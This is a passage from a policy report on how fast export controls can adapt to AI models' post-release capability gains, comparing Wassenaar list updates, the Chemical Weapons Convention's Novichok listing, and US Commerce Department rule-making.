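None of these experiments shows whether a gain keeps growing. The closest thing to a record over time is *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested one unchanged model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on the same 50 bugs. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but showed no statistically significant improvement in the number of bugs fixed. With 50 bugs, the test could have missed a small improvement.

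### Where the gains are shrinking and where they are growing

General-purpose agent software seems to add less to new models than it did to older ones. The survey's SWE-bench Verified figures show this for four models, each run with at least two different programs.

| Model | Released | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
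| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |

Gains inevitably shrink somewhat as scores approach 100%, but they also shrink when measured as odds of success. The best program roughly doubled the odds for GPT-4o and raised them by about a tenth for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is rough because the survey does not cover the same programs for every model.

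A likely reason is that developers now train models to work as agents before release. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) added features to agent software one at a time and measured the effect on machine-learning tasks. Letting the model run code itself helped by far the most. Elaborate search methods and teams of agents brought no significant further gain. Their simple agent matched or beat four elaborate systems with every leading model they tried. One of those systems did slightly better than the simple agent, but only with the smaller Gemma 4.

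Agents still do better when their software is fitted to a single job. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents had four hours to make computer programs run faster. Agents with fixed software made the programs 1.44 times as fast on average, while agents that could rewrite their own software as they worked reached 1.70 times at lower cost. Agents whose software had been tuned beforehand on other tasks reached 1.28 times, less than those with fixed software. Such gains take hours, and a tester who has not seen the job cannot measure them in advance.

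Fine-tuning is also becoming easier for outsiders, because AI agents can now do much of it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents raw pretrained models to train further. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own trained versions scored 51.1%. By November, *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reported 35.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 with standard software and 42.3% with improved software. If the two sets of scores are comparable, agents went from less than half of the developers' score to more than four-fifths of it in eight months. The raw models had plenty of room to improve, so the result is weaker evidence about models that their developers have already trained well.

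Of the gains models make after release, the gain from extra computing at the time of use is growing most clearly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons, the length of hacking task they can complete, at a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The best models managed tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. At the doubling time AISI had estimated in February 2026, this sevenfold rise would have taken about 13 months without the larger token limit. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger limit than older ones do.

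This ability is available on the day of release to anyone who can pay for the tokens, and it reaches more people as computing gets cheaper. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a token budget 20 times larger would cost as much in about 16 months as the smaller one does today. It would probably take longer for any one model, because part of the fall in price comes from switching to newer, more efficient models.

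Extra computing does not help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised token budgets well beyond the usual limits on several benchmarks. Average scores rose by about 12 points on very hard maths problems and on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on medical conversations and on a software test whose usual budget was already large. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave three models between 20 and 80 minutes to find bugs in interactive software and found no sign that more time alone would make up for their weaknesses.

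Hacking is among the abilities that improve most with extra computing. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on short hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by trying out an attack. In these exercises the models were also told whether they had succeeded, which they could often find out when attacking a real target too.

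### Why a release-day test gives only a lower bound

Suppose a control list covered any model that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks with 80% reliability. By AISI's figures, a leading model would stay off the list if the tester allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, but would go on it if the tester allowed 50 million. A test result is therefore of little use to list-makers unless they know the token budget and agent software used. Even a test with ample tokens and good software shows only what the tester could get the model to do by that date.

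Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for later gains, but it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy a score of 25% on this point because the policy acknowledged the uncertainty about later improvements but did not specify how large a margin it required. The measurements above don't settle the size either, since they range from no detectable gain in six months to 35 points in five months, and few of them concern dangerous abilities.

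A training-compute threshold does not capture most of these gains. Prompts, tools, agent software and longer running times add nothing to a model's training compute, and fine-tuning usually adds less than 1%. Even the extra 20% from reasoning training would leave a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A control-list entry on model weights has a similar gap, because agent software can spread separately from the weights. Gundlach and colleagues note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. They found that changing the agent software could make it up to 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy in some cases, while other models gained little or did worse.

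Governments' options after a late discovery depend on who holds the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can limit token budgets, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people can keep improving their copies, and governments cannot recall those copies by revising a control list entry.

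## How the Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list already covers computers, electronics and some hacking tools, which makes it an obvious place for an international export control on AI models. Its members agree on changes to the list once a year, in December, and each change must then become law separately in 42 countries.

### One cycle, from proposal to law

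A change starts as a proposal from a member government. States choose an entry's technical thresholds to target only particularly relevant transfers and do little harm to competitiveness, according to Brockmann's *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (2019). Members also consider whether countries outside the group already sell the item, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They can drop an item that has become widely available, such as software that has entered the public domain.

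During the year, government specialists discuss the proposals in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). This group and the other subsidiary bodies can only prepare recommendations, according to NTI. The plenary, a meeting of all the members usually held in December, makes the decision. It approves proposals that have reached consensus, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains.

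Any participating government can stop a change at two points. It can object during the expert discussions, so that no agreed text reaches the plenary, or at the plenary. Outsiders seldom learn who objected, because the discussions are confidential.

The arrangement publishes changes to its lists quickly. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and the new lists were published the next day, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Members should then adopt the changes "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. At this stage a government can leave its own law unchanged, but it cannot stop the others from acting.

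A proposal that narrowly misses one plenary has to wait a year for the next. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published in late 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, states that adding a technology can take up to three years. William Reinsch, who co-wrote it, ran US export controls under President Clinton, so the figure deserves some weight. But the article gives no example and doesn't specify whether the three years include adoption into national law. A proposal that failed at two plenaries and passed at the third would take nearly three years to pass, before any exporter had to comply with it.

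### How long national adoption takes

The last stage is easier to measure. The table below gives the lag between a Wassenaar decision and its implementation in US or EU law. Plenary dates for 2018, 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from the chair's statements. For the other years, the lag is counted from mid-December and marked "about".

| Wassenaar decisions | Adopted by | In force | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
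| December 2014 | United States | 21 May 2015 | about 5 |
| 5–6 December 2018, some new technologies | United States | 23 May 2019 | 5.5 |
| December 2019, six new technologies | United States | 5 October 2020 | about 10 |
| December 2021, four new technologies | United States | 15 August 2022 | about 8 |
| December 2021, the rest | United States | 24 February 2023 | about 14 |
| 30 November 2023 | EU | 8 November 2024 | 11.3 |
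| 4–5 December 2024 | EU | 15 November 2025 | 11.3 |
| 3–4 December 2025 | EU | 20 November 2026 | 11.5 |

Several of the shorter US lags are for rules that covered only priority items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) covered only technologies that were new and essential to national security, and left the rest for a later rule. A 2020 rule of the same name did this for six more technologies, but took almost twice as long. After the 2021 decisions, the rule for the remaining items (2023) came six months later than the rule for the priority items.

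The EU updates its list more slowly but very regularly. Its dual-use regulation delegates to the European Commission the power to change the list without new legislation. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses of this power and others in the regulation between September 2021 and December 2025, six of which updated the list. Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object to each update.

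That objection period accounts for only a small part of the lag. It began nine months after the plenary of December 2024. The Commission took six months after the plenary to send documents to Parliament and the Council, the body that represents the member governments. It consulted national experts in June 2025, adopted the text on 8 September and published it on 14 November, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) and its publication record show. The delay may be partly because the Commission waits to combine the year's decisions from several export control groups, then replaces the whole list, which fills most of a 251-page document.

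Britain seems to follow a similar calendar. It laid changes to its lists before Parliament on 3 November 2026 and planned to bring them into force on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). If the changes include the 2025 Wassenaar decisions, Britain lags by almost twelve months.

### The intrusion software entry

Badly worded entries can take much longer. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control tools for intrusion software, the kind of program a spyware company might sell to a government. France and Britain had proposed the controls because of human rights concerns, according to joint comments to the US government from the digital-rights group EFF (2015) and other organisations.

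The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or make the device run an outsider's instructions. The entry controlled systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical knowledge, so sending such knowledge by email can be an export.

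The difficulty was that defenders do much of the same work as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone may write a short program to prove the flaw is dangerous, then send the program and an explanation to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is abroad, the researcher may have exported technology for developing intrusion software.

The EU adopted the entries in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015). The Bureau of Industry and Security missed its own target of September 2014 and published a draft on 20 May 2015. The draft covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weak points, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau also planned to refuse most applications for products that could exploit zero-days,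 flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

The bureau did not have to ask for comments, because US law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from that requirement. The next day it put the December 2014 decisions straight into force as a final rule. If it had treated the intrusion entries the same way, the faulty wording would have become US law in 2015.

Almost 300 comments came in. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the main complaints were that the entries were too broad, described the intended products inaccurately, and imposed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business. Another was that the control on technology could cripple security research.

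The US government renegotiated the text with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own draft. The revised version, released in December 2017, used the phrase "command and control", which describes an attacker's control panel better than the old wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software. It exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. It also exempted products that only provide basic software updates, which, like intrusion tools, change the code on other people's machines.

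The bureau published its rule on 21 October 2021, nearly four years later. To reduce the licensing burden, it added an exception that allows exports to most destinations without a licence, with tighter conditions for some governments and countries. The bureau counted 980 shipments in the existing product categories in 2020 and expected 120 of them to need an application under the new rule. The controls took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, and the bureau finalised them that May.

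| Step | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Wassenaar text to US draft | December 2013 | May 2015 | 17 |
| US draft to repaired Wassenaar text | May 2015 | December 2017 | 31 |
| Repaired text to US rule in force | December 2017 | March 2022 | 51 |
| Whole process | December 2013 | March 2022 | 99 |

The members took four years from the original decision to agree on better wording, or 31 months from the draft that set off the protests. But the longest delay came after that agreement, so the consensus rule explains less than half of the eight years. The dispute also delayed controls on internet surveillance equipment, which were in the same 2015 draft and drew far fewer comments but took effect only with the rest.

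An entry for AI models with hacking abilities would have a similar problem, because the same model can find flaws for both attackers and defenders.

### Russia and the consensus rule

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement to block updates to the control list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission also blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the export control groups agreed in 2024. CSIS points out that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that any attempt would need a unanimous decision, including Russia's own vote.

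The members still reach consensus, but on a narrower range of items. In 2024 they agreed on new controls for sub-orbital spacecraft and for technology to make metal powders used in 3D printing. In 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. They have not agreed on the controls that many of them want for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment.

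The evidence about Russia comes mostly from governments that oppose it, and confidentiality makes their account hard to check. Russia also can't be the only cause of slow decisions. In 2019 Brockmann already reported criticism that growing membership made consensus harder, and found that AI and other fast-moving technologies were straining the export control groups. The pandemic then interrupted the meetings. Members agreed on list changes in December 2021, but the plenary at the end of 2022 was the first since 2019.

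### Matching national controls

Governments that want stricter controls have responded by writing similar entries into their own laws. CSIS's timeline for 2024 begins on 2 February, when France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all acted within three days in September, and Norway joined them in October.

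The US rule encouraged other countries to take part by letting exporters ship certain technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted eleven eligible countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology.

This route can be much faster for an individual country. If France had instead made a Wassenaar proposal in February 2024, the plenary could have approved it that December at the earliest. At the EU's usual pace, the control would then have taken effect in November 2025, 21 months after France's national control. This comparison slightly overstates the national route's advantage because it leaves out the time France spent preparing its own rule.

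For the EU as a whole, the new route was no faster than a successful plenary decision. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* describes a Commission white paper of 24 January 2024 that called for a way to add items that some members of the export control groups had blocked. EU law allowed the Commission to amend the EU list only in line with commitments that member states had accepted in such groups or through treaties. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement had not adopted them.

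This allowed the EU to act with the agreement of its 27 members instead of all 42 Wassenaar states. The EU put the extra items in a new "500 series", which includes entry 4A506 for quantum computers. The series took effect on 15 November 2025, nearly 22 months after the white paper and on the same day as the decisions of the December 2024 plenary. The advantage of this route was avoiding a veto that could have blocked the items indefinitely.

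The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026. It combines the 2025 decisions of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with more commitments of the EU's own, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists several additions to the 500 series:

- equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, and for the masks that carry those patterns
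- equipment for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium
- equipment for cleaning single wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips
- a wider range of integrated circuits

The update also covers equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants. It became binding on 20 November, so the EU's process for bypassing the plenary now follows much the same yearly schedule as the plenary.

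Matching controls also reach fewer countries. States outside Wassenaar often copy its lists, and CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel as examples. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), head of the arrangement's secretariat, said that it holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A national control lacks that audience at first, but it can still be effective if only a few countries make the product, as with advanced chipmaking machines, where Dutch and Japanese controls matter a great deal.

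National lists can differ in wording and scope, which creates gaps. Inside the EU's single market, a firm can move most goods freely from a country that controls their export to one that does not, then export them from the EU there. EU law partly closes these gaps by letting a member state require a licence for an item on another member's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published its latest collection of these lists in July 2026.

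China is not a member of Wassenaar or of the group with matching controls. A diplomatic source told the South China Morning Post that China has never applied to join Wassenaar, although it has borrowed from the arrangement's lists for its own controls on drones and other items. China's absence is a serious gap for controls on AI models, since the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese. China could adopt a Wassenaar entry voluntarily, but neither Wassenaar nor the group would oblige it to.

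### What the lists cover in AI

The Wassenaar lists contain no entry for model weights or for AI software in general, and the chair's summary of the 2025 changes mentions neither. In late 2024 CSIS described work to bring highly advanced AI applications into the arrangement, but that work has not yet produced an entry for either.

The lists cover some of the hardware behind AI, including certain semiconductors, advanced computers and lithography machines. They can also cover a program that uses AI if it is specially designed for a purpose on the list. The entry for intrusion software, for example, probably does not cover a general-purpose model that can break into a company network, because its developer did not design it specially for that purpose. The entry might cover agent software built to direct attacks.

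The EU's September 2026 update goes further on hardware by adding advanced computing chips, but neither the Brussels Times nor AEB mentions model weights among the additions. The United States introduced a control on the weights of some closed models on its own in January 2025 but never enforced it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

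Even a new Wassenaar entry on model weights would probably not restrict open-weight models in the United States, where export rules generally do not apply to published software.

The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026. If members agreed on an entry for model weights there, and the EU kept to its recent pace, the entry would bind EU exporters in about November 2027. If a government first proposed the entry in 2027, EU exporters would not have to comply until about November 2028, even if no other member objected.

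## How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes its schedules

Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a deadline for almost every step in changing its lists of chemicals. A change binds all 193 members on the same day, including any that opposed it. The members have changed the lists only once, when they added the Novichok nerve agents and a group of chemicals called carbamates. That change took effect 600 days after it was formally proposed, and the Novichok agents had been public knowledge for about 26 years before anyone proposed adding them.

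### What the schedules do

The treaty's three schedules sort chemicals by toxicity, past use in warfare and commercial usefulness, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions*. Schedule 1 lists poisons with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses and Schedule 3 chemicals have more, so both are subject to lighter rules.

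When a chemical is placed on Schedule 1, governments take on duties described in *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. A government must declare facilities that make the chemical, even for medical research or for protection against attack. It must also describe a new facility 180 days before work begins there, report each year on past and planned production, give notice of transfers to other members and admit inspectors. The burden falls on few organisations. In Canada, about 140 report to the national authority, and the OPCW can inspect 31 of them, according to Senator Mary Coyle's speech *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (Senate of Canada, 2022).

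Some entries name a single chemical, while others cover a family of chemicals that share a core structure but differ in the groups attached to it. The entry that covers sarin, for example, also covers soman and many close relatives, so a chemist can't avoid it by adding a carbon atom.

### The timetable in Article XV

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. Under Article XV, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. At the conference, a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

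The drafters created a simpler procedure for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, and it applies to every change to the schedules. It works as follows:

1. A member government sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and promptly passes it on to all members.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates its consequences.
3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, recommends that the members adopt or reject it.
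4. The members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it stands.
5. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties, which all members can attend, decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies the members of an approved change, which takes effect 180 days later unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

The fourth step is a form of tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. If any government objects, the proposal goes to the Conference, which tries to reach consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. One government can therefore delay a change to the schedules but, unlike under Wassenaar, can't veto it.

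The shortest possible time depends on how quickly the Director-General and the Council act, because their deadlines are upper limits. The 90 days for objections and the usual 180 days before entry into force add up to 270 days, or about nine months. If the Council uses its full 90 days, the total is 360 days. The Director-General's 60 days run at the same time as the Council's 90, so they don't add to the total. In an emergency, the Council could recommend a wait shorter than 180 days, and the objection period would then be the main delay.

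### Why Novichok agents stayed off the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, revealed the programme in the Moscow press in 1992, before the treaty opened for signature. Yet the schedules that came into force with the treaty in 1997 omitted the Novichok agents. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir, but no government proposed adding the agents to the schedules until 2018.

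The main obstacle to listing the Novichok agents was a lack of evidence. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011 but could not confirm what they were. Publications gave different structures, and none contained toxicity data the board could check. Some of the structures appeared in Soviet chemistry papers from around 1970, but those papers mentioned pesticides, not weapons. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, adds that when delegates later debated the listing, they often worried about spreading dangerous knowledge. Governments that knew more may have kept quiet for the same reason, since an entry has to describe the chemical it covers.

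On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain said it was highly likely that Russia was implicated, but Russia denied involvement. The attack provided the physical evidence that the advisory board had lacked. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any schedule.

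Several governments soon called for a change. Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April, and two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft one, but the Director-General cannot start the procedure. On 30 June, Dawn Sturgess came into contact with the poison in nearby Amesbury, and she later died from it. On 3 July the advisory board recommended that members consider changing the schedules, but no state started the procedure until October.

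### Two proposals and an objection

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to the schedules on 16 October 2018, more than seven months after the Salisbury attack. Their diplomats said that one of the families included the Salisbury agent. Both families were extremely broad, because each allowed four attached groups to vary, with up to ten carbon atoms in each group.

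Kelle calculates how many molecules one family covers. There are 879 possible groups with one to ten carbon atoms, not counting ring-shaped groups. Two of the four positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two positions are on the same nitrogen atom, so their order does not matter and there are 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The family therefore covers 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion, possible molecules.

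Russia complained that many of these chemicals might not be very toxic and that two families might not be enough. It submitted its own proposal on 29 November, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Two of the proposal's five parts covered the same kinds of chemicals as the joint proposal, but only seven molecules in all. The other three covered one more suspected Novichok agent, a group of 14 chemicals called formaldoximes, and two families of carbamates that had appeared in US Army patents in the 1980s.

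The Director-General found that the formaldoximes did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted the five parts of its proposal as a package, the Council voted to reject them all in February 2019. The Council had recommended the joint proposal in January. Russia dissociated itself from that decision without blocking it, then formally objected on 9 April, a few days before the objection period ended. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package, so both proposals went to the Conference.

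The table compares the treaty's deadlines with the progress of the joint proposal. Most of the dates come from two 2019 OPCW documents, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*.

| Step | Treaty deadline | Date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint proposal | – | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days after receiving the proposal | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
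| Council's recommendation | 90 days after receiving the proposal | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia's objection | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Notification | None | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months, mostly because the Conference holds only one regular session a year.

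The governments used the delay to negotiate. Russia wanted to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September, Russia dropped the formaldoximes from its own proposal. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia stopped opposing the joint proposal after other states accepted the Russian alternative. The Conference then adopted both by consensus with "one fall of the gavel", according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The delay therefore also made the list somewhat longer.

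At the same session, Russia and China objected to the OPCW's budget, and the United States called for a roll-call vote. If Russia had refused to join the consensus on the nerve agents, the other members could have tried to outvote it in the same way.

### From the treaty to national law

The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) makes clear that the change needed no ratification. Members had to report transfers of the newly listed chemicals from 7 June 2020, but they had until 2 October 2020 to declare any previously undeclared facility that already worked with them. The first declaration of such a facility could therefore have reached the OPCW as late as 717 days after the joint proposal, and the first inspection came after that.

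Canada co-sponsored the proposal but appears to have been late in accepting it. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, almost eight months after the rest of the world. The Government of Canada's treaty database gives the same date, and neither source explains the difference.

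The date most likely marks the end of Canada's own procedure for approving treaties. The government presented the change to Parliament as a treaty in March 2020, although the convention did not require it to. The database also gives Canada later dates than other countries for changes to several other treaties' annexes, including the 2019 changes to the lists of protected species. Under Article XV, the new entries bound Canada internationally on 7 June 2020, the same day as the other parties, and Coyle gave that date in her speech.

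Canada took much longer to correct its statute, which contained a copy of the original schedules. On the day the government presented the change to Parliament, it also introduced a bill to delete the copy and rely on the list on the OPCW's website, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020). That bill failed to pass, and a second died at the 2021 election. A third, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, became law on 20 June 2024, more than four years after the schedules changed. Coyle argued that the bill "merely prevents confusion" and did not change Canada's obligations. But a national law that refers to the current international list avoids this last delay.

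### The general purpose criterion

The poison used in Salisbury was on none of the Convention's schedules, but it was still a chemical weapon because the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against toxic chemicals, and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers even ordinary industrial chemicals such as chlorine when someone uses them to attack a town.

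The schedules state that they only identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. Before the Novichok agents were listed, laboratories could work with them without the declarations and inspections required for Schedule 1 chemicals, but nobody could lawfully make or keep them as weapons.

The new list proved incomplete within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent of the Novichok group. The OPCW found that this agent combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither, even though the list covered a family of 300 billion molecules. Kelle concludes that no list of chemicals will ever be complete, but the general purpose criterion still made the attack illegal.

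Such a broad ban is harder to enforce than a list, because inspectors can identify a chemical more easily than they can establish what someone intends to do with it. Listing a chemical also helps investigators. The OPCW has since added data on some of the newly listed chemicals to the database its laboratories use to identify samples, and the Council approved these additions in March 2021 and March 2022.

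Members do not appear to have changed the schedules, or formally proposed to, since the change to Schedule 1 in 2020. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a record of the treaty's status from 2022 or later, lists that change and changes to the annex on verification in 1999 and 2005, but none since. The academics Stefano Costanzi and Gregory Koblentz discussed further changes in a 2021 talk, in response to the Navalny case.

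### What carries over to AI

An AI treaty could copy the procedure fairly easily. Deadlines would stop a proposal from drifting, tacit acceptance would settle uncontroversial changes, and a vote would prevent a single state from blocking the rest. On the chemical timetable, an undisputed change to a compute threshold would bind every member about a year after a government proposed it. An AI treaty could also let its technical staff make proposals, a power the OPCW's Director-General lacked in 2018. (Some treaty bodies have stronger powers still.)

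The timetable suits chemistry much better than AI. Few new warfare agents appear in a decade, and the Novichok agents were decades old when the members listed them. A listed nerve agent doesn't become more poisonous over time, but an AI model can improve after release. With AI, the Director-General's evaluation could be out of date before the Conference voted on it.

The general purpose criterion would be harder to copy. It works because nearly every state has already agreed to give up chemical weapons, and governments have no comparable agreement on AI. It also depends on what the holder intends. If a developer released a general-purpose model for harmless reasons and someone else later used it for an attack, a broad ban on harmful uses would cover the attack but not the release. A model might even cause harm that nobody intended.

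Listing an AI model late could also do more lasting damage than listing a chemical late. In 2018, the OPCW's advisory board found no commercial source for the suspected Novichok agents, so anyone who wanted them would probably have had to make them. A published AI model can simply be downloaded, and adding it to a control list afterwards doesn't recall the copies.

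## How quickly the United States changes its export rules on AI

The US Commerce Department can change its export rules on AI in a day, because it needs no other government's consent and no treaty imposes a waiting period. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new model, the department ordered the company to cut off the model's foreign users. But the department took three years to restrict Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres abroad, a practice it had described as a problem in October 2023, and most of that time passed before it made the decision.

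### How a rule can bind before anyone comments on it

Most US agencies must publish a draft of a rule change, invite comments and leave some time before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security from all three requirements. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relied on this exemption and took effect the day it appeared, without a published draft.

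The bureau can still publish a draft first, as it did for intrusion software in 2015. When it is in a hurry, it issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once or within weeks, and invites comments afterwards. "Interim" means only that the bureau may revise the rule later, and firms must obey it until then.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first big revision of its AI chip controls, defends the bureau's short notice periods against criticism from firms that wanted longer ones. The bureau argued that a six-month delay to the original rule of October 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The argument is at least as strong for model weights, since a buyer needs to download them only once.

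Issuing a rule before taking public comments makes for a rougher rule. The October 2022 rule drew 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other firms would stop lawful exports to be safe. Another, who had spoken to the bureau shortly after publication, said it had not seemed ready to explain the rule. The bureau denied that the rule was that hard to understand, but it simplified some calculations. It also acknowledged that it had expected some unintended effects and had asked for comments partly to find them.

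The quickest tool is an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

| Instrument | Who must comply | When it binds | Public comments |
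|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Nobody, until a final version appears | On the date set in the final version | Before it binds |
| Interim final rule | All exporters of the items | On publication or soon after | After publication |
| Final rule without a draft | All exporters of the items | As early as publication | None required |
| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | On receipt | None |

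### Four years of chip rules

The table shows the main steps in the US controls on advanced AI chips. The last column gives the number of months from the start of a workaround, or from the earliest firm date for it, until the response became binding.

| Date | Step | Workaround it addressed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China | – | – |
| 17 November 2023 | New limits on chips' performance and density | Chips redesigned to stay under the 2022 limits | about 12 |
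| 5 December 2024 | Wider control of foreign-made products | – | – |
| 15 January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of chips, and a control on model weights (never enforced) | Purchases through third countries | – |
| 16 January 2025 | Stricter customer checks by chip manufacturers | – | – |
| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia about its H20 chip | A chip designed to stay under the 2023 limits | about 17 |
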